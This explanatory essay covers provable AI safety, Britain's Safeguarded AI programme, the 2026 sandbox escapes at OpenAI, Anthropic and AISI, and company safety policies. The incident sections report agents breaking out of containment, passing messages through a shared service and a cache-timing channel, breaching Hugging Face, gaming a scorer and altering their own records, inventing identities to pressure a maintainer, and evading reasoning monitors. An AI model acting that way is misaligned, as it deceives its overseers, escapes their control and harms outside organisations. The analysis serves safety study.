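The researchers therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and monitoring whether the world behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, a trustworthy backup takes over. The monitor checks the assumptions, which the proof can't do, although some critics find it odd that a guaranteed system should need one.

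### Can anyone model enough of the world?

The main objection is that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. This could rule out certain software bugs, but it couldn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, although manufacturers have good reason to want one.

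Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and they are more complicated. Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of what it simulates. A map of one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes.

Supporters reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank's world model predicts only that people's total water use will stay within a range, not when they will shower. This is a good answer for a water tank and could work for an electricity grid or a warehouse, where engineers already know the relevant limits. It also meets the demand for complete data, because a range can cover whatever nobody has measured.

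The same method doesn't work for a chatbot. To guarantee that a chatbot's advice never harms anyone, the verifier would need a cautious model that allows for almost any reaction from the reader, and it would then reject nearly every reply. Some supporters accept this and don't recommend the approach for chatbots, which is a large exception given how many people use them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more general reply, that if an AI system can carry out a complicated plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to build an adequate model of it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan before it approves anything.

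A less serious objection comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), who worried that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A new theory of gravity, for example, is unlikely to change whether the water tank overflows.

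### DNA machines and moving the difficulty

The sharpest dispute has been about machines that make DNA to order. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He understood them to want a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

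Omohundro has replied that the proposal was for something simpler, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. This meets the objection, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. But the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, and the board still has to decide without a proof which sequences are safe.

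The critics' objection has a basis in the proposal itself. Dalrymple and colleagues describe machines that can't make certain known pathogens, which would need only a list of those pathogens. But they also describe an AI system that verifies whether a new sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, which would need the kind of biological model that the critics say nobody can build.

Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly that a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down.

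Both are right about the water tank. The difficulty has moved into a list of five assumptions, which is useful because a water engineer who knows nothing about AI can check most of them. For an AI system that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice, the list would be far longer, and nobody would know when it was complete.

An approved output could also contain a hidden message, as in Lampson's example of the bill. If the tank's AI system can choose among 101 inflow settings, it could send a 256-bit key in about 40 minutes to someone watching the valve. Supporters suggest also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for some mathematical problems, but a useful controller normally has many acceptable settings.

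### What can be proved about a neural network

Proving properties of the AI system itself is harder than proving properties of a gate around it. One method calculates the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. Suppose an artificial neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 1 and 1.1 and b is between 0.5 and 0.6. The output must be between 1.4 and 1.7. If an output is dangerous only when it reaches 2, the neuron is safe for every input in those ranges, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

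The ranges soon become too wide. If two neurons both output the same number x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. A tool that tracks their ranges separately calculates only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. The Linux verifier rejected the safe 800-byte program for the same reason.

An exact method can instead consider each neuron's on and off cases separately, but 300 neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. In 2017 researchers ruled out most combinations early, which let them prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size. One property was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

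Such properties relate a network's outputs to precisely defined inputs. Another common one is that small changes to an image don't change how the network classifies it. Nobody can state "gives honest advice" in this form. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about it. He also warns against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because rounding errors cause faults in real networks.

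Many supporters accept his point about size, so they put a gate around the network. They could also use a neural certificate, a second mathematical object that proves something about the system the network controls. For a pendulum with friction, the energy can serve as a certificate that it will come to rest, since the energy falls as long as the pendulum moves. For a complicated machine, an AI system could search for a similar quantity, and a small trusted program would check it. The search may fail, but a correct checker will reject a wrong certificate.

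### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. Dalrymple designed and originally directed the programme. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in places like power grids and factories. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

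In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine British teams would develop such guarantees for areas including infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme, but it cancelled the competition for that funding in late 2025, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon be able to do much of the work anyway, and that the competition would probably have had no winner. ARIA moved the money into open-source tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

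ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the agency had wanted to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, which ends in 2027, will concentrate on making society more resilient. She expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar point, but Ammann regards it as a reason to build better auditing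 tools.

ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announces £20 million for teams that will work in eight-week sprints, using AI to prove important software secure. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team building a product can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a separate team will attack the result with AI tools. This is a tougher test than a proof alone because attackers can exploit anything the specification left out. The next deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026.

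ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, including ones to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices. As of October 2026, its page describes no finished demonstration of an AI system running a physical process under a guarantee. The page features a project on medicine supply chains, whose team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models, and is now working with companies on applications.

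After two years, it is too early to call the whole approach a failure, because much of the money went into basic theory. But the original claim was that guarantees could cover AI in the physical world, and the programme has moved towards software, where researchers already had a good record of completing proofs. Success there would make networks harder to attack, but it would not show that anyone can model a physical setting such as a hospital.

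### Proofs about the boundary

A narrower proposal focuses on the equipment around the AI system, without proving anything about the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that they think may be feasible even if their larger ambitions aren't: AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, remote off switches, and sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

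*Governable AI* (2025) describes a module that sits between an AI system and the machinery it controls, and enforces fixed rules. The AI system runs on a separate device and has no direct connection to the motors or valves. The paper assumes that any attack comes through software, which excludes, for example, a robot that solders a wire around the module. The paper aims only to make the rules unbreakable and doesn't examine whether they are good enough.

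Robotics engineers have worked this way for years. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that their controllers define forbidden states and correct any command that would lead to one. Many safeguards on language models, by contrast, only flag a bad output after the model produces it. The comparison slightly favors robotics, because a robot arm's position is much easier to define than a harmful sentence.

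Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues for physical limits that hold whatever the software does. He gives two reasons for not relying on software. Having an AI system verify the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in a simplified form, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. And any specification of an ambiguous idea like "harm" will be incomplete.

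The second reason is stronger, because more computing power won't make people agree on what counts as harm. NP-completeness, like undecidability, is a worst-case result, and engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems that arise in practice.

For the water tank, a physical limit could be an overflow pipe just below the rim. The inflow can exceed the town's use by at most 8 cm per minute, so a pipe that can drain faster than that will stop the tank from overflowing even if the gauge sticks and somebody hacks the gate. The pipe needs no software and no world model of the AI system. But it can still get blocked, and it doesn't keep the pumps from running dry, so the town would want the gate as well. The pipe and the gate depend on different assumptions, so using both is much safer than using either alone.

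Physical limits suit physical harms. No pipe can stop an AI system from persuading an operator to open a valve by hand.

### Who would demand the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof once their systems pass some threshold of risk or capability, much as reactor operators do. Society would choose the acceptable level of risk, and a regulator could challenge each assumption in the world model. They admit that technical solutions aren't enough unless people adopt them worldwide, but they leave most of the politics to others.

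The proposal gives two reasons why developers and governments might cooperate. First, tools and specifications are expensive to create but cheap to reuse, so the cost of verifying each new system should fall. Second, rival countries could check a certificate without trusting each other, as they check compliance with some nuclear treaties.

The second reason holds only if users know that the certificate belongs to the system in use. A customer who reaches an AI system over the internet can't tell which program is running. Supporters propose cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips, but these need inspectors and trusted manufacturers, so the certificate doesn't remove the need for trust. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and notes that the value of a proof depends on who is prepared to rely on it.

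ARIA can pay people to write proofs, but it can't make AI developers use them. The first customers will probably be organisations that already have to justify their safety to someone else, such as a water company with a strict regulator, which has good reason to buy a verified gate for its valves. A chatbot company has much less reason to ask for a proof, and nobody can yet write the specification it would need.

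## The 2026 escapes from AI test environments

When OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of its newest models in the summer of 2026, it relied on a sandbox rather than a mathematical guarantee to contain them. In July, agents running on two of those models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Within weeks, the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in their own tests had also acted against outsiders.

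### What OpenAI intended and what it enforced

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work for customers. Containment therefore depended on the sandbox, which OpenAI described in its first disclosure as "a highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet connection but needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that fetched packages from outside and stored them.

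In August, OpenAI published a technical report that covers four boundaries:

| Boundary | What OpenAI intended | What it enforced | Who could have stopped the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between agents and the internet | Agents would get outside material only through controlled services | It blocked direct connections, but flaws in the package service left an indirect route | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in May |
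| Between one run and another | Each run would work in its own container | The containers were separate, but many runs shared the package service and the same credentials for it | The same team also saw agents exchanging messages in May |
| Between agents and the package service | Agents would only download packages | Agents could leave files there, and in June they took administrator control | On-call staff, who received an alert on 27 June |
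| Between agents and other people's systems | Agents would attack only the test targets | Nothing, once an agent was online | OpenAI, which didn't know about the attack; Hugging Face could only defend its own systems |

Everyone in the report with the power to stop a run worked for OpenAI.

### From the first messages to the breach

The early signs came from training runs. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to get online.

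On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

This was the best chance to prevent what followed. The alarm had worked, and the responders had found the cause and could have ended the run. But no rule required them to, and each agent was supposed to be hacking as part of its test.

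The agents' traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found the administrator-level takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new copy, blocked the flaws they knew about and restricted what agents could request. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 Universal Time on 8 July.

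The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The FAA similarly didn't know that the Boeing test pilot had reacted slowly in the simulator, though in OpenAI's case there is no sign that anyone concealed anything.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

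Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI matched credentials that its agents had collected with ones stolen from Hugging Face, and it made the incident public the next day.

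OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two organisations identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

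METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, disagree with OpenAI about its purpose. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the required answers by a shortcut within hours of making contact with one another. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This account is based on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and it explains why the agents kept going when they already had the answers.

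The tasks themselves contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Training had made this worse. OpenAI had trained the main model, which it never intended to release, to be persistent and to collaborate. In some training tasks the intended tools didn't work, and agents that got around the problem by tampering with their surroundings still earned a reward. This in effect rewarded agents for looking for gaps in the boundary, and OpenAI later found that such probing had become more common during one of the model's training runs.

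### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, a low rate that still caused harm because there were so many runs.

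Anthropic had told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Describing a restriction that wasn't enforced may be worse than not mentioning one, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as simulated parts of the test.

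Three models were involved. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack every time. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model had first reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

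Anthropic considers these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. This fairly describes how Claude got online, since internet access had been left open. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had noticed its mistake. Anthropic is encouraged that the newest model behaved best but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

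The earliest incident happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything either. Hindustan Times reports that by September the company had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

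AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so agents didn't have to breach a boundary to get online. Like OpenAI, it had also switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent had not been instructed to deceive anyone. AISI hadn't prohibited deception because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told.

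Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These figures don't reliably show how often a model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained campaign, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI is unsure how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
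| Intended internet access | Through controlled services only | None | Open |
| Actual internet access | Open to agents that exploited flaws | Open by mistake | Open |
| Harm to outsiders | Agents breached Hugging Face and misused other accounts | Agents breached three organisations | AISI found no real-world harm |
| Time before staff noticed | Eight days | Up to three months | Up to three days |
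| Who noticed | Security monitoring | A review prompted by OpenAI's case | Security monitoring |

AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its alert on 28 July. The sandbox around its own systems held, though no agent tried to break it. The institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. It concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

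### Was an impossibility theorem at work?

These failures can be explained without an impossibility theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no checker can block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. OpenAI's sandbox only had to block every route to the internet, whatever the agents ran, which didn't require distinguishing harmful programs from harmless ones. Disconnecting the machines from the network would have been enough.

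*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at them around the world. In October OpenAI chose a less demanding form of isolation, in which models in training use stored copies of web pages. Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

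The escapes resulted from ordinary faults, which included all three gaps described in the first section. OpenAI's designers modelled the package service as a source of packages and overlooked that it was also a way out and a place to leave messages. Lampson's confinement rules would have caught this, because the service kept data between uses and OpenAI was wrong to trust it. The flaws in the service's code and Anthropic's open connection belong to the build gap, and the decision of 27 June belongs to the enforcement gap.

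Theory explains why OpenAI needed a boundary. A hacking test is useful only if agents can write and run almost any program, and no method can correctly check every such program in advance. The boundary was supposed to make that check unnecessary, but it consisted of large, unverified software, so its security depended on how well OpenAI had searched for flaws.

After July, OpenAI reduced the number of services that agents could reach and set other AI agents to attack the remaining ones. The attacks revealed vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It is reassuring that OpenAI found them first, but a search like this can't prove that none are left.

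### Badly built sandboxes or loss of control

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Plenty of evidence supports a mundane explanation. OpenAI shared credentials between runs, set tasks that no model had ever solved, and let a run continue after an alert. Anthropic didn't check whether a connection was closed. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its policy on internet access as models improved. A careful security engineer could have prevented most of this with decades-old methods.

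Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

OpenAI says that its agents' attacks on its own systems were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, and agents from a different model carried out some of them. But agents did gain administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

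Bad sandboxes also explain only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of agents on separate tasks joined forces or why some altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. Bad sandboxes don't explain AISI's case either, in which the agent didn't need to escape and used its freedom to deceive a stranger. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this kind of behavior "genie behavior", which fits because the agents were pursuing the goal people had given them, but in a way nobody wanted.

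Some of the dispute is about the meaning of "loss of control". A United Nations scientific panel defined it in September as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July. It could still stop them, and did so within about a day of the alert on 19 July, but for more than a week it didn't know that it needed to. On this definition the incident was a partial loss of control. It ended because the agents were still running on machines that OpenAI could switch off. Switching off those machines wouldn't have stopped an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, but none of the three bodies reports that this happened.

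Counts of incidents are inconclusive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, but the publicity in July probably led more people to report incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges at least 80 incidents. OpenAI replied that every large developer faces such risks, according to Inc. Russia.

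The evidence so far is mixed on whether better sandboxes can keep up with better models. After two months of work on its defences, OpenAI had another containment failure, but it responded in minutes instead of days. On 20 September, it found that an agent in a training run had used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later.

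OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, still thinks that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

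### From test agents to agents in use

The agents in all these tests ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the July activity, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked Claude's activity. OpenAI supports its claim with preliminary experiments. Using the instructions and harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record that OpenAI tested.

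These results suggest that an ordinary customer's agent is now much less likely to repeat the events of July, but the two safeguards work very differently. The instructions are a stated constraint, and the experiment shows only that the models usually follow it. The reviewing model is closer to a runtime monitor, since it can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. However, it can make mistakes, and users may approve requests without reading them. Its flags are also useful only if somebody acts on them, as the alert of 27 June showed. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the July events.

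OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This moves the burden of proof towards showing that the activity is safe, as a British reactor's safety case does, but OpenAI answers only to itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's safety post of 18 November, adds that a central control can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never built an off switch.

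Agents in ordinary use are often less isolated than agents under test. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats use by the company's staff as a separate stage with its own safeguards. Employees can give a model access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, and at this stage it relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. OpenAI's September guidelines covered only training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

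On the same day in November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent anything. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. A sandbox would have been little help, because an agent that handles email needs permission to send it.

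OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

The Australian Medicare portal case is harder to classify. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* groups it with the incidents that led OpenAI to change how it trains models. Neither account attributes it to a customer's agent, so it is better evidence of repeated containment failures in OpenAI's testing and training than of deployed agents attacking governments. The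 distinction hardly matters to whoever runs the website, since they had no say in OpenAI's sandbox and could rely only on their own security.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that, in some tests, the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But the system OpenAI used in its replay of the July events relies partly on reading agents' reasoning, and the agents in July were remarkably open about what they were doing.

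## Company safety policies

OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule for serious alerts, and only OpenAI can enforce it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks.

Developers set out many of their safety rules in a frontier safety policy. The policy names some dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold. This lets a company commit to safeguards before it knows which model will be dangerous.

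### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI has two safety policy documents. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework overlaps with it, explains how the company meets its legal duties, and sorts abilities into three tiers. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

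OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are much vaguer, and the company calls most of them exploratory. Its policy is therefore least developed for the risk most relevant to containment.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests to estimate whether the model has reached a new capability level. The framework states that some tests can help rule this out, but also that a single round of testing shows only the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. These statements are hard to reconcile, since a lower limit can't rule out much. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it may treat the model as if it had. It did this on 7 August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

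Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule the decision. OpenAI may not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it decides what level is acceptable, so it seldom needs a formal waiver. The 2025 version of the framework still includes a waiver that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

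OpenAI can also rewrite its policy, whereas a nuclear reactor operator can't amend its own licence. The company's lawyers oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and present important ones to a committee of the board. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish them, so the public may learn about a weaker rule a month after it takes effect.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now intends to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

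Anthropic's main reason was that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops alone, because less careful developers then set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

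The argument about competitors is partly right. If one of three leading companies stops, customers and researchers can move to the other two, and the danger remains. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. A promise that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is also weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

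The change shows how little the original pledge could bind Anthropic, which removed it by publishing a new version of its policy. The pledge still had some value, because a company that breaks a public promise has to explain itself. Anthropic has also not given up on slowing down. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. That is consistent with the February decision, because in the new policy Anthropic objects only to pausing alone.

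### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in August and September:

| What stopped | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Began on 28 August |
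| Training and internal use of its most capable models | On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued during the company's August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers examined suspended workloads one at a time and let each resume once it met new security requirements. Some Astra training continued under the strictest of these requirements while many other Astra workloads remained paused.

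OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Before July, the company mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest and didn't cover every test or training run in which a model used tools.

It's harder to say whether the policy caused the August pause. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and Lehane says the framework requires the company to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI was therefore replacing its rules while applying them, and it wrote the new security standard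 and then decided whether its own systems met it.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that AI agents OpenAI set to attack its own defences escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate them. The agents also found a way to send one another messages by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. Disconnecting the machines from the internet doesn't close this kind of covert timing channel, which Lampson's work led security engineers to look for. OpenAI patched the flaws it found and added checks for agents trying to collaborate.

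OpenAI found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new defences on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what would count as better. The isolation constrains the agents as long as it holds, but only OpenAI's stated plan constrains the company, which can reconnect the machines whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

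### Safety cases without a regulator

In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should prepare a safety case, as reactor operators do, before a frontier training run. OpenAI's governance framework already requires a similar document before the company releases a model. The document must justify accepting the remaining risk and include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

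Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the form of the safety case without most of the practice behind it. Engineers in older industries list hazards while they design a system, record what they did about each one, and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model, so they end up arguing that the model is safe because nobody has found a serious problem in testing. An engine manufacturer also tests its engines, but it bases its argument on design decisions made over years.

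This undermines one of the main arguments for using safety cases in AI, which is their record in other industries. Those industries achieved that record through the whole practice, so a company that copies only the final document can't expect the same results.

The July breach supports the criticism. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so a safety case about release wouldn't have covered it. A safety case that began with the training plan might have led somebody to ask what agents would learn from being rewarded for tampering with their surroundings.

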